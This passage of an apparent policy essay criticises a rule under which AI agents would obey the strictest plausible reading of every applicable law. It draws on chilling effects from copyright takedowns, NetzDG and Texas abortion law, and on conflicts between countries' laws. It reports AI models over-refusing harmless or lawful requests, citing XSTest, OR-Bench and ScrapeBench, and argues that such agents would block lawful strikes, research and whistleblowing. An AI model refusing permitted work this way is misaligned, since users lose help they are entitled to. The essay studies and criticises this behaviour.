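If wrongly suppressing speech is twice as bad as wrongly permitting it, suppression makes sense only when *p* is above two-thirds. An AI agent that refuses whenever *p* reaches 5% behaves as if wrongly permitting speech were 19 times as bad as wrongly suppressing it. A 5% threshold might be too lenient for instructions on making a nerve agent, but it is far too strict for a restaurant review.

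Schauer's argument depends on free speech having special value, so it doesn't automatically cover scraping a website or dismissing an employee. It is also hard to measure how much speech any law chills, because nobody can count the articles that editors dropped. The best evidence comes from intermediaries, which keep some records of what they refuse.

### Copyright takedowns

A website that hosts an author's work may face the same lawsuit as the author but has much less to gain from publishing it. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for wilfully infringing the copyright in a single work, while an obscure video may earn its host a few cents. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material when a copyright holder complains. A host that receives a complaint therefore risks ruinous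 damages if it keeps the video and loses almost nothing by removing it, even if the video is lawful.

Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. Most of the services said they removed material even when unsure the complaint was sound, and four removed everything they received a complaint about. One service would ask a copyright holder to withdraw a complaint about material that looked like fair use (lawful copying for purposes such as criticism or parody), but it removed the material if the holder refused. Services with loyal communities and few complaints were more willing to push back.

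Researchers and law students also examined by hand a random sample of just over 1,800 takedown requests, drawn from more than 108 million that an archive had collected over six months in 2013. About 28% raised questions about their validity, and about 7% raised a question of fair use. In about 4%, the targeted material didn't match the work the sender said was infringed. For example, a request to remove a song by the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, Google was acting on 97.5% of the requests it received.

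In a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, an even higher share, about 70%, raised serious questions. But one person had sent more than half of the requests, and excluding hers lowers the share to about 37%.

A questionable request may still be valid, since a court might decide a fair use question in the copyright holder's favour. Google received more than 99% of the notices in the archive, and a critic in Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* complained that news reports had applied the results to piracy requests in general. Google helped fund the research, though Urban and colleagues say it had no influence on the results. But they gave the sender the benefit of the doubt when the material was already gone (26% of the main sample), so they may have missed some bad requests.

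Stanford CIS (2021), a research centre on internet law, adds that many studies of over-removal come from academics or advocates who want lawful material to stay online. The centre would like more data from copyright holders and defamation victims, including data on hosts that fail to remove unlawful material.

The DMCA lets users object to a removal by sending a counter-notice, but the samples contained no sign that anyone had sent one. Services told Urban and colleagues that users rarely do. A right to appeal an AI agent's refusal might likewise do little for people who don't know about it or who need help before the appeal is decided.

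### Germany's 24-hour deadline

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) seemed likely to cause similar problems. From 2018, large social networks had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal posts within seven days, or risk fines of up to €50 million. Critics expected the networks to delete anything doubtful.

In *Germany's NetzDG* (2018), William Echikson and Olivia Knodt examined the networks' first reports under the law and found little sign that they were removing lawful posts as a precaution. Facebook had removed 21.2% of the posts that people reported under NetzDG, and Twitter only 10.8%. One likely reason is that NetzDG punished systematic failures, so a network risked little by keeping one borderline post, whereas a host can owe large copyright damages for a single file.

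These numbers don't rule out excessive removal, because the networks also deleted many posts under their own community rules, and most of those deletions didn't appear in the NetzDG statistics. *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), a report by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined comments that had disappeared from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels. Legal experts judged more than 98% of the German ones lawful. But page owners and commenters can delete comments too, and networks can set stricter rules than the law, so nobody knows how many of the comments would have stayed up without NetzDG.

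The German experience is more encouraging for people who design penalties than for supporters of the strictest-plausible rule, because an agent that ignores penalties would treat a borderline post the same way under NetzDG as under American copyright law.

### Doctors and vague exceptions

Doctors are also intermediaries of a kind, because patients need their help to get lawful treatment. In September 2021, Texas banned most abortions after about six weeks, with an exception for medical emergencies, which the statute didn't define in detail. Private citizens could sue for at least $10,000 from anyone who helped with an illegal abortion.

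In the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* (2022), Anjali Nambiar and colleagues described the effects at two Dallas hospitals on 28 patients who had serious complications at 22 weeks of pregnancy or earlier, mostly because their waters had broken far too soon. Doctors waited an average of nine days, until the patient's life was in immediate danger, before offering to end the pregnancy. Of these patients, 57% developed a serious health problem, compared with 33% of similar patients elsewhere who ended the pregnancy straight away.

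The group was small, and the comparison came from research in other states. The law may also have required some of the delay, and that part would not be a chilling effect. But some doctors seem to have been more cautious than necessary. The Texas Supreme Court later held that, under the exception in the state's broader 2022 ban, doctors need not wait until death is imminent. The legislature added a similar clarification to the law in 2025.

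The health research organisation KFF surveyed 569 American obstetricians and gynaecologists for *A National Survey of OBGYNs' Experiences After Dobbs* (2023). In states that banned abortion, 40% said they had felt constrained in treating miscarriages and other emergencies. These are doctors' own reports, so they can't show how many patients went without lawful care.

Doctors generally care about their patients, and some still held back. A company that develops AI agents has no such relationship with the people its agents refuse, and the strictest-plausible rule would prevent it from taking the legal risk even if it were willing. A hospital's agent would decline to book the procedure as long as the strictest reading of the exception had at least a 5% chance of being right.

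### How often AI models refuse lawful requests

Many early chatbots refused harmless requests. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used 250 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024), which used 80,000 prompts, found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

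Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, showed refusal rates well under 1% for ordinary harmless requests.

The ScrapeBench results suggest that those low rates may not hold for requests that sound unlawful but aren't. When told to ignore a site's rules, Claude Opus 4.6 refused almost as often at sites that allowed scraping as at sites that prohibited it. That instruction is suspicious, so this isn't a normal refusal rate. But the task was lawful at the sites that allowed scraping, and the agent could have checked whether they did.

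Even a perfect score on an over-refusal test would be weak evidence of how a model would handle lawful requests under the strictest-plausible rule. The tests mostly use requests that their designers consider clearly acceptable, but the rule would most affect requests that lawyers disagree about. The tests also measure current models, which have not been instructed to obey bills, forecasts and every strict reading of the law.

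A low average refusal rate can hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose one request in a thousand concerns a strike or a protest, and a model refuses half of those and nothing else. Its overall refusal rate of 0.05% would look excellent in a system card. A more informative test would have lawyers estimate the legal risk of each request, then check how the model's refusals vary with that risk and with the kind of person asking.

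Refusals might also depend on who is asking. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a law-following agent could learn, without anyone intending it, that men commit more violent crimes than women. It might then refuse a man's request but grant the same request from a woman. A very low threshold for refusal would make this worse, because a slight difference in suspicion could lead to a refusal.

### When the agent decides

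A good lawyer often explains a legal risk and lets the client decide whether to take it. A filmmaker might learn that using a news clip carries a 20% chance of losing a copyright case, and decide that the scene is worth the risk. American lawyers may not help with conduct they know to be criminal or fraudulent, but the American Bar Association's Model Rules expressly allow them to help a client make a good-faith effort to determine what the law means. An agent following the strictest-plausible rule would refuse to edit the clip into the film, even if the filmmaker understood the risk, had insurance and wanted to settle the question in court.

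The agent's caution has some merit, because many users can't judge legal risk, and an agent that went along with them could get them fined or fired. But this is mainly a reason to explain the risk clearly. It justifies refusing when other people would bear the harm, or when the user doesn't seem to understand the explanation.

An agent's reading of the law also affects far more people than a lawyer's. If one cautious lawyer turns the filmmaker away, another may take the job, but a model that misreads fair use can turn away a great many filmmakers at once. O'Keefe and colleagues add that developers have to decide whether a law-following agent should follow a statute's literal text or its purpose, and how it should treat laws that favour consumers over companies or the reverse. Agents will apply those choices automatically and on a large scale.

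Reliance on the same cautious model could particularly discourage test cases, in which somebody breaks or risks breaking a doubtful law so that a court can rule on it. Suppose fifty groups want to challenge a doubtful ban on leafleting, and each consults its own adviser and follows the advice. If each adviser independently has a 90% chance of advising against the challenge, the chance that at least one group goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. If all fifty rely on one model that gives them all the same answer, also with a 90% chance of advising against it, the chance is only 10%.

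### How disobedience improves the law

Mulligan (2008), in *Perfect Enforcement Of Law*, lists early examples of technology that makes laws harder to break, including red-light cameras and web crawlers that look for illegal music files. These tools catch people after they break the law. An agent that refuses to act goes further by preventing the offence, so no court hears about it.

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law*, argues that such technology can stop legal systems from developing, and compares law to an evolving species. A species needs genetic variation because natural selection can only act on existing traits. Law similarly needs variation in how people behave and how officials respond, so that legislators and judges can see which rules no longer seem fair. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s, and some later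 repealed them.

In his 2013 blog post *The Value of Breaking the Law*, Schneier highlights a similar argument about same-sex marriage. Minnesota legalised it in 2013, but the state's sodomy laws had effectively made homosexuality illegal until 2001. If the police had caught every offender, few people there would have known an openly gay couple, and it is hard to see how a majority would have come to support their right to marry.

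Civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law to protest it, would also become harder. Stanford CIS (2010) gives the example of Rosa Parks, whose arrest in 1955 for refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger led to the Montgomery bus boycott. If the bus had physically kept her out of the front seats, she would not have been arrested and there would have been no court case.

The same piece asks whether anybody would refuse to make murder impossible if they could, and surely nobody would. Custers accepts that most deviations from the law are bad, just as most mutations are, and thinks society should decide which laws require unconditional compliance. The case against perfect enforcement is therefore strongest for laws that people seriously dispute and weakest for laws against violence, but the strictest-plausible rule treats both kinds of law the same way.

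Custers also denies that citizens have a right to break the law. He wants police officers and judges to be free not to enforce it, and to explain themselves when they don't. Thomas (2024) similarly argues that the state has a duty not to fully enforce its own law, though other considerations can outweigh that duty. Neither claims that a private company's software must help people commit offences.

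But if an agent refuses before anything happens, officials can't choose to be lenient. A police officer can ignore a teenager selling lemonade without a permit. If the teenager's agent won't order the lemons, the officer has nothing to decide, and the council may never notice that its permit rule is silly.

Laws about AI could be especially hard to correct. Guenther warns in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that when governments use AI to perfect compliance, the regulation of AI comes to depend on AI. If people wanted to test a bad rule about AI agents, their own agents might not help them.

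### Can people simply do without the agent?

If an AI agent refuses to write a leaflet, the user can still write it without legal penalty. People organised strikes and exposed corruption long before AI existed, so the rule might seem to deny users only a convenience.

This reply is good today, but it will weaken as people come to depend on agents. Writing individually to 500 colleagues takes about 42 hours at five minutes each, while an agent might do it in a few minutes. An organiser without an agent can still do as much as one could in 1990, but employers didn't have agents then, and a group working by hand will struggle against an employer that uses one.

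People may also lose the skills they would need to manage without an agent. The worry that firms will stop training junior accountants also applies to union organisers and local reporters. If agents run the print shop, the payment service and the town hall's booking desk, people who don't use an agent themselves will still need the cooperation of other people's agents.

An agent's refusal could also discourage people who are able to act without its help. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that fear of punishment can't fully explain why people hold back. When they are unsure what is acceptable, they also tend to conform to what they think others expect. A nervous worker who hears from a trusted assistant that a petition "may be unlawful" might drop it without checking. People could then come to see following the assistant's strict reading as what decent people do, even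 if a court would reject that reading.

Confident users with technical skills could continue by switching to an open-weight model, so the burden would fall mainly on people who use whatever model their employer, school or phone provides.

### Strict laws and the means of control

Governments often want to restrict protest, but legislatures and courts sometimes reject their strictest attempts. In early 2023, the British government asked Parliament to let the police impose conditions on protests that caused "more than minor" disruption. The House of Lords rejected the wording, so ministers introduced it through regulations that June. The High Court ruled in 2024 that they had no power to do this, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025. An agent following the strictest-plausible rule might have avoided disruptive protests from the time ministers first proposed the wording until the last appeal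 failed.

Journalists and researchers face similar uncertainty. Some American academics wanted to create fake profiles on job websites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. The sites' terms of service prohibited fake profiles, and breaking those terms was a crime under a strict reading of a federal computer crime statute. The academics sued in 2016, and in 2020 a federal court held that the statute didn't cover their plans. An agent following the rule would have refused to help them until then. Outsiders rely on such tests to discover how automated systems affect people, so losing them would directly weaken collective control.

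Whistleblowers often have to handle information that the law normally protects. A nurse who suspects her hospital of billing fraud may need to show patient records to a lawyer. American health privacy rules allow this if she believes in good faith that the hospital is acting unlawfully. But an AI agent can't be certain of her good faith, and might refuse to sort the records for her because there is a small chance the exception doesn't apply.

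Legal rights offer limited protection under the formula. Only legal requirements determine what the agent may do, and a right to strike or protest is a permission, so it helps only by making a particular prohibition less likely to bind. If free speech law gives a protester a 90% chance of defeating a ban in court, the ban still has a 10% chance of standing, and an agent with a 5% threshold will obey it.

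All of this could happen in one small strike. Suppose forty non-union workers at an American frozen-food warehouse want to walk out for a day over unsafe conditions, and they ask an AI agent to plan the day and write to their colleagues. Federal law generally protects such walkouts, as the Supreme Court held in 1962 in a case about seven employees who left a bitterly cold machine shop. Assume that a court would find the workers' whole plan lawful. The probabilities below are invented.

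| Part of the plan | Why the agent objects | Chance that the restriction binds | What the agent will help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk out on Monday morning, when deliveries arrive | On a strict reading, the workers are liable for any food that thaws | 15% | A walkout when the warehouse is empty |
| Picket at the main gate | On a strict reading, they can't picket a gate that other companies' drivers use | 10% | A picket away from the gate |
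| Invite supporters to gather outside | A pending state bill would ban organising a gathering that slows traffic | 8% | A strike that nobody outside hears about |

The worry about thawing food is reasonable. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), the Supreme Court let a concrete company sue a union whose drivers had walked off the job with wet concrete in their trucks. The Court faulted the union for not taking reasonable precautions, but accepted that a risk of spoiled goods doesn't by itself remove a strike's protection. A competent lawyer would probably tell the warehouse workers to close the freezer doors and warn a manager as they left, and then help with the rest.

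With a 5% threshold, the agent objects to all three parts of the plan. It will help organise a strike only at an empty warehouse, away from the gate and without publicity. Such a strike is lawful on every plausible reading of the law because it puts no pressure on the employer.

The company also has an agent, and wants to hire temporary replacements for Monday. Federal law has long allowed this during a strike, and no serious reading of the law prohibits it, so the company's agent can start placing advertisements immediately.

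## What happens when the strictest laws of different places conflict?

The warehouse workers only had to worry about American law. An agent that works across borders may have to satisfy several countries' laws at once, and sometimes no action would satisfy them all. The strictest-plausible rule then gives no answer. When it does give one, people everywhere may end up living under the most restrictive law any government has made.

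Courts have dealt with such conflicts for centuries, usually by deciding which place's law applies and disregarding the others. They seldom apply every place's prohibitions at once.

### When "strictest" has an answer

Speed limits are easy to rank. A driver who obeys a limit of 50 km/h also obeys a limit of 80, so 50 is stricter. In the formula's terms, one law is stricter than another if its set of allowed acts fits entirely inside the other's. When all the counted laws fit inside each other like this, the agent just obeys the innermost one. The same is true of maximum pesticide levels and minimum notice periods. (Even speeds get harder if one of the rules sets a minimum, as some motorways do.)

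Many laws from different places can't be ranked by strictness. Quebec requires French on product labels and Mexico requires Spanish. Neither law is stricter, because a label in only one of these languages breaks the other law. An agent can still comply with both by using a bilingual label, but it is then following a combination of rules that neither legislature enacted.

If one law requires a company to keep a customer's records for five years and another requires it to erase them after two, the company can't comply with both in the third year. Asking which law is stricter doesn't help, because a privacy campaigner would say the duty to erase and a fraud investigator would say the duty to keep.

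A low plausibility threshold creates some of these conflicts by itself. Suppose a statute is so badly drafted that lawyers disagree about whether it requires a hospital to keep an old scan or delete it, and the "keep" reading has an 80% chance of being right and the "delete" reading 20%. An agent with a 5% threshold must follow both readings, which is impossible. The same would happen with any split between 5% and 95%. Raising the threshold above 50% solves this problem, because two contradictory readings can't both be more likely than not. But it doesn't resolve a conflict between two countries' laws, because both laws may be certain to apply.

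### Doing nothing takes a side

Because some laws require action, an agent can't always stay legal by refusing a task. When one law requires keeping records and another requires deleting them, an agent that refuses to decide still obeys one of the two, and which one depends on how somebody set up the computer. The records will stay on the disk unless something else, such as a nightly script, deletes them.

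OpenAI faced roughly this kind of conflict in 2025. Newspapers were suing it over copyright, and that May an American judge ordered it to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that privacy laws might require it to delete. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased. One exception applies when a company has a legal duty to keep the data, but the duty must come from EU or member state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. Another exception, for data needed for legal claims, may well have covered OpenAI. On a strict reading, though, it's hard to argue that a copyright case in New York requires keeping a Belgian teenager's conversations about her homework. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended that September.

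### A German phone company and an Iranian bank

In 1996, the EU adopted a regulation, usually called the Blocking Statute, to protect European companies from American sanctions that reach beyond American territory. Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions* (2022) explains that Article 5 of the statute prohibits EU companies and citizens from complying with requirements based on the foreign laws listed in its annex.

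Some of the sanctions on Iran that the United States reimposed in 2018 were "secondary" sanctions, which threaten to penalize foreign companies that deal with anyone on an American blacklist. The blacklist included Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank whose Hamburg branch got its telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland. Telekom Deutschland ended the contracts within two weeks of the sanctions being reimposed. Its parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its revenue in the United States. Plesner's *First ruling on the EU Blocking Statute against US secondary sanctions* (2021) describes the company's choice as one between breaching an American sanctions statute and breaching the EU Blocking Statute.

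The bank sued, arguing that the terminations broke Article 5 and were therefore invalid under German civil law, according to Linklaters' *The CJEU rules on the interpretation of Article 5*. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep providing the service until the ordinary notice periods ran out. An appeal court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what Article 5 required.

In December 2021, the Court held in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has given the company a specific order, which Noerr's *EU Blocking Regulation vs US secondary sanctions* calls unsurprising. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons if national law allows that. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying the sanctions, it has to prove that it wasn't. If it can't, a national court can undo the termination, unless this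 would hurt the company out of proportion to the Blocking Statute's aims. In weighing this, the court has to consider how much money the company could lose and how likely that loss is.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling went. Mondaq's *Locked-in by the EU Blocking Ordinance* reads it as invalidating any termination that the sanctions somehow "motivated". That reading seems too strong, given the condition about disproportionate harm. Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* finds the judgment more nuanced than the Advocate General's advice to the Court.

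A company in Telekom's position can look for a genuine commercial reason to drop the customer, or ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions. According to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*, the Hamburg appeal court thought permission was hard to get and that the risk of losing money wasn't enough on its own. If neither is possible, the company can work out which breach would cost it less.

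An agent following the strictest-plausible rule would have these options:

| What the agent could do | American sanctions | Blocking Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Keep serving the bank | Breaks them | Complies |
| End the contracts because of the sanctions | Complies | Breaks it |
| End the contracts for an unrelated reason | Complies | Complies, if the company can prove the reason |
| Ask for permission and keep serving the bank meanwhile | Breaks them | Complies |

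Whether Telekom broke the Blocking Statute depended on its motive, and an agent following the strictest-plausible rule would have the forbidden motive. It would be ending the contracts because it treats American law as a requirement, and its logs could be used to prove that in court. If it made up a commercial reason, it would be deceiving the judge. So the permitted set is empty unless the company really did want to drop the bank for some other reason.

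The conflict over Iranian banks has eased since September 2025, when the EU reimposed many of its own sanctions on Iran. The Blocking Statute also covers American measures against Cuba, on which the EU and the United States still disagree.

### An American warrant for European email

A similar conflict arises when American authorities want data that a company stores in Europe. Microsoft spent more than four years fighting a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if they store it abroad.

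By contrast, Article 48 of the GDPR gives effect to a foreign court's order to disclose personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which countries help each other collect evidence. The article isn't an absolute ban, because it still allows data to be sent abroad on the GDPR's other grounds.

Suppose a federal court in New York orders an American email provider to produce the messages of a man in Lyon whom prosecutors suspect of fraud. The provider keeps them in Dublin. A careful legal department might proceed like this:

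1. It asks the prosecutors to use the EU's agreement with the United States on legal assistance, so that the Irish authorities collect the messages. This is slower, and the prosecutors may refuse.
2. It looks for another ground for the transfer. The GDPR allows transfers to protect somebody's life, which clearly doesn't fit a fraud case. It also allows some that are necessary for legal claims, and lawyers could argue for a while about whether that fits.
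3. It asks the New York court to withdraw or narrow the order out of respect for European law.
4. If the court refuses, the company chooses between contempt of court in New York and a possible fine in Europe.

Nobody can promise European customers how a conflict between American and European law will end. In June 2025, the French Senate asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to the American government without France's approval. He said he couldn't, but said it had never happened.

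An agent following the strictest-plausible rule could take the first three steps too, and it can usually withhold the messages while the court considers the objection. But it gets stuck at the fourth step. By then the American order certainly binds, so the agent can't refuse, and it can't comply either if the strict reading of Article 48 has even a 5% chance of being right. A company would compare the penalties, or weigh the importance of the fraud case against the suspect's privacy, but the formula includes none of these. To act, the agent needs another rule or a person it can refer the decision to.

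### State AI laws and the federal government

Conflicts between laws also arise within one country. In the United States, the Trump administration has been trying to displace state AI laws since December 2025. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) created a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and threatened those states with the loss of some broadband funding. But as Taft's *Executive Order 14365* points out, the order didn't overturn any state law. It instructed federal agencies but didn't create a new rule for, say, an employer in Denver.

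In March 2026, the administration asked Congress to do what the order couldn't and stop states from regulating AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). It also didn't want states to "unduly burden" people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, a principle close to the opposite of the strictest-plausible rule.

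The most direct clash was over discrimination. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* (2026), the department argued that the Act itself compelled discrimination by race, sex and religion, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the Act in May, before any court ruled.

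The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, has a different objection. According to its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company that steers its AI system's answers away from what consumers expect may be deceiving them, even if it does this to comply with a state law. Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy* notes that the FTC has the same complaint about Colorado's new law, because AI companies could still be liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products.

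Some of these objections are harder for an agent to meet than others. Suppose a recruitment company's agent ranks applicants for a hospital in Denver and places women too low. A strict reading of Colorado's original Act would require a correction. The company can meet the FTC's objection by telling the hospital what it has corrected and why, though according to National Law Review (2026), the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to counter any contrary impression from the company's marketing. The objection to the correction itself is harder to meet. Since 1991, federal employment law has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. An agent that followed strict readings of both laws could neither leave the ranking alone nor adjust the scores. It could still comply with both by declining to rank anyone, because nothing requires the hospital to use software, but the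 hospital would lose the service.

The US Constitution also settles such conflicts by making valid federal law override conflicting state law. The company therefore has to obey only one of the two laws, although nobody may know which until a court decides. The strictest-plausible rule counts both as long as each has at least a 5% chance of being the one that binds, so the agent faces a conflict between requirements that can't both be legally binding.

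By early December 2026, the administration had won much less than it wanted. Broadband Breakfast observed in late November that the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws had consisted of an order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute". The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the FTC has no power to displace state law. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the Justice Department announced a broader "Super Intelligence Task Force" in November, which takes over the earlier task force's work.

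Meanwhile, state laws still apply. Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images took effect on 1 August, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued to stop it, but AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a federal court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue. xAI has appealed.

Congress may soon face the ordering problem. If the FRONTIER Act leaves in place state laws that are "more protective" than the federal one, someone will have to decide what that means. Keith quotes Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, who complains that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. It isn't obvious whether a law that requires an identity check to protect children from some websites is more protective than one that forbids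 keeping a copy of their passports to protect them from data thieves.

### How courts pick one law

In 1960, a New York couple took a friend for a weekend drive to Canada and crashed in Ontario. The injured friend sued the driver in New York. Ontario law then barred passengers from suing a driver who had given them a free ride, but New York law didn't. In *Babcock v. Jackson* (1963), New York's highest court applied New York law because everyone in the car lived there, the trip had started there and Ontario had little interest in the outcome. It added that Ontario's rules of the road would usually decide whether somebody had driven carelessly in Ontario. A court could therefore apply different places' laws to different issues in the same case, but only one place's law to each issue.

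Choice-of-law rules determine which place's law applies. For most civil wrongs, the EU applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, unless both parties live in the same country or the case is much more closely connected to another country. Businesses can usually choose which law governs their contracts.

Courts also limit where a statute applies. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court therefore refused to let Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sue under an American securities fraud law.

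When two countries' laws reach the same act, a court may give way out of respect for the other country (comity). Comity is flexible and therefore unreliable. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), French aircraft makers told the US Supreme Court that a French statute made it a crime to send evidence to a foreign court. The Court held that American judges could order them to produce it anyway, after weighing factors such as the importance of the documents, where they came from and each country's interests. France had rarely enforced the statute. The best-known conviction under it, in 2007, resulted in a €10,000 fine for a lawyer. An agent following the strictest-plausible rule would still treat the statute as an absolute bar.

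Supporters of the rule might cite *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), in which London reinsurers argued that an American court should respect British law, which allowed their conduct. The Supreme Court saw no real conflict, since the companies could have obeyed both countries' laws by following the stricter American one. So courts do sometimes apply the stricter law. But California and the other plaintiffs claimed that the reinsurers had set out to affect the American insurance market and had succeeded. The Court didn't suggest that a London company should follow American law when it insures property in Britain.

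### What an agent would have to know

To choose one law as a court does, an agent would need to know a lot about places and people. Suppose a Brazilian travel agency gives its customers an AI agent that a Californian company built and runs on servers in Ireland. A customer in Lisbon asks it to write and post a harsh review of a hotel in Istanbul whose owner lives in Berlin. The locations that Kolt and colleagues list as possible bases for choosing the law are in at least six countries.

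| Whose location counts | Country | What the agent would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The servers | Ireland | Which data centre is handling the request, which may change from day to day |
| The developer | United States | Very little |
| The deployer | Brazil | Where the travel agency is based |
| The user | Portugal | Where the customer is now, even if her connection makes her appear to be elsewhere |
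| The people affected | Germany and Turkey, plus wherever readers are | Who owns the hotel, where his reputation matters and who will read the review |

Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents could use live location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that specify which law applies. The agents would also need a regularly updated database of each place's law, and someone would have to test whether they can work out which law applies. These measures help much less with the hotel owner than with the user and deployer, because he hasn't signed a contract or shared his location. Looking up his home address might raise a privacy problem.

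The choice-of-law rules have gaps too. The EU's general rule for civil wrongs excludes defamation, partly because member states couldn't agree on a rule for it, so courts in Berlin and Lisbon might apply different laws to the same review.

The strictest-plausible rule seems simpler because the agent can obey the laws of both Portugal and Turkey instead of choosing between them. A user also gains nothing by pretending to be somewhere with lax laws, which helps against fraudsters. The place-of-damage rule partly shares this advantage, because a fraudster can't change where the victims are. But the agent still needs to know every place whose law might apply, and readers of an online review could be anywhere. To be safe, it would have to check the review against the speech laws of almost every country.

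### When one strict law applies everywhere

Companies sometimes follow a foreign law worldwide even when no law requires it. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains why this often happens with EU law. The EU's market is too big for most companies to give up, and its regulators can enforce their rules, which tend to be strict. The rules mostly cover things that can't easily move away, such as sales to European consumers. Following one standard everywhere must also be cheaper for the company than running separate versions.

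Apple's response to two EU rules shows how much the last condition matters. The EU required phones to have USB-C charging ports, and in 2023 Apple put them on its new iPhones worldwide, since making two kinds of phone would have been inconvenient. The EU also required Apple to allow rival app stores, and in 2024 Apple used software to limit that change to Europe.

AI agents resemble the app store more than the charging port because they are software. A developer can often give users in Paris and Nairobi different rules at little cost, so some EU rules would apply only in the EU. But an agent applying the strictest-plausible rule with a worldwide list of jurisdictions would follow those EU rules everywhere, along with the laws of countries that Bradford's account leaves out. A country with half a million people can't normally make the world's companies change their products, but under the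 strictest-plausible rule its parliament could change what every agent that follows it does.

The EU's top court has been cautious about applying EU law outside the EU. Europeans can ask a search engine to remove certain links from the results for their names, such as links to outdated reports about an old debt. In 2015, the French data protection authority, CNIL, ordered Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine worldwide, and later fined it €100,000 for refusing. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law doesn't require worldwide removal. Google had to remove the links from its versions for all EU member states and prevent, or at least seriously discourage, users in the EU from reaching them through other versions. The Court noted that many countries don't recognise a right to have links removed, or strike a different balance between privacy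 and the public's access to information.

The Court also left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in a particular case after weighing the two rights. That exception is probably enough to make worldwide removal a plausible requirement. An agent with a 5% threshold might then hide a European politician's old scandal from readers in Mexico City, even though the Court declined to require worldwide removal as a general rule.

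### Living under laws made elsewhere

A single high standard has benefits. Developers can build and test one version, users know what to expect when they travel, and people whose own governments have neglected an issue get some protection. Microsoft announced that it would extend the GDPR's main rights to consumers worldwide when the law took effect, which seems unlikely to have hurt a customer in Nigeria.

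But the customer in Nigeria had no vote on the GDPR. She has little hope of persuading the European Parliament to change a rule she dislikes, since no politician there will lose a seat by ignoring her. If her own parliament chooses a more lenient rule, agents will disregard it. The strictest-law policy, which was supposed to preserve people's control over their institutions, would then transfer much of that control to foreign legislatures. At the debate about state AI laws that Keith covered, the privacy advocate Alan Butler suggested that Congress identify the strongest state protections and match them in national law. That is a better way to get a high standard, because Americans could also vote to change the rules.

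Following the strictest law does the most harm when the law restricts speech, because the strictest speech laws often come from authoritarian governments. Hong Kong's 2020 national security law makes it a crime to ask a foreign country to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China. Article 38 extends the law to acts outside Hong Kong by people who aren't permanent residents, which as written covers nearly everyone on Earth. Hong Kong police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for the capture of activists who live abroad.

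Suppose a woman in Toronto asks her agent to draft a letter urging her member of parliament to support sanctions on Hong Kong officials. Canadian law lets her send it. Whether the agent will write it depends on what "binds" means in the formula. If a law binds whenever a court somewhere might convict her, the agent has to refuse, and a government she can't vote for has stopped her from writing to her own representative. If a law binds only when a court with proper authority over her would apply it, the Hong Kong law doesn't bind her. The second reading is sensible, but it requires the agent to decide which place's law applies, and the rule was supposed to avoid that decision.

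### Counting only democratic law

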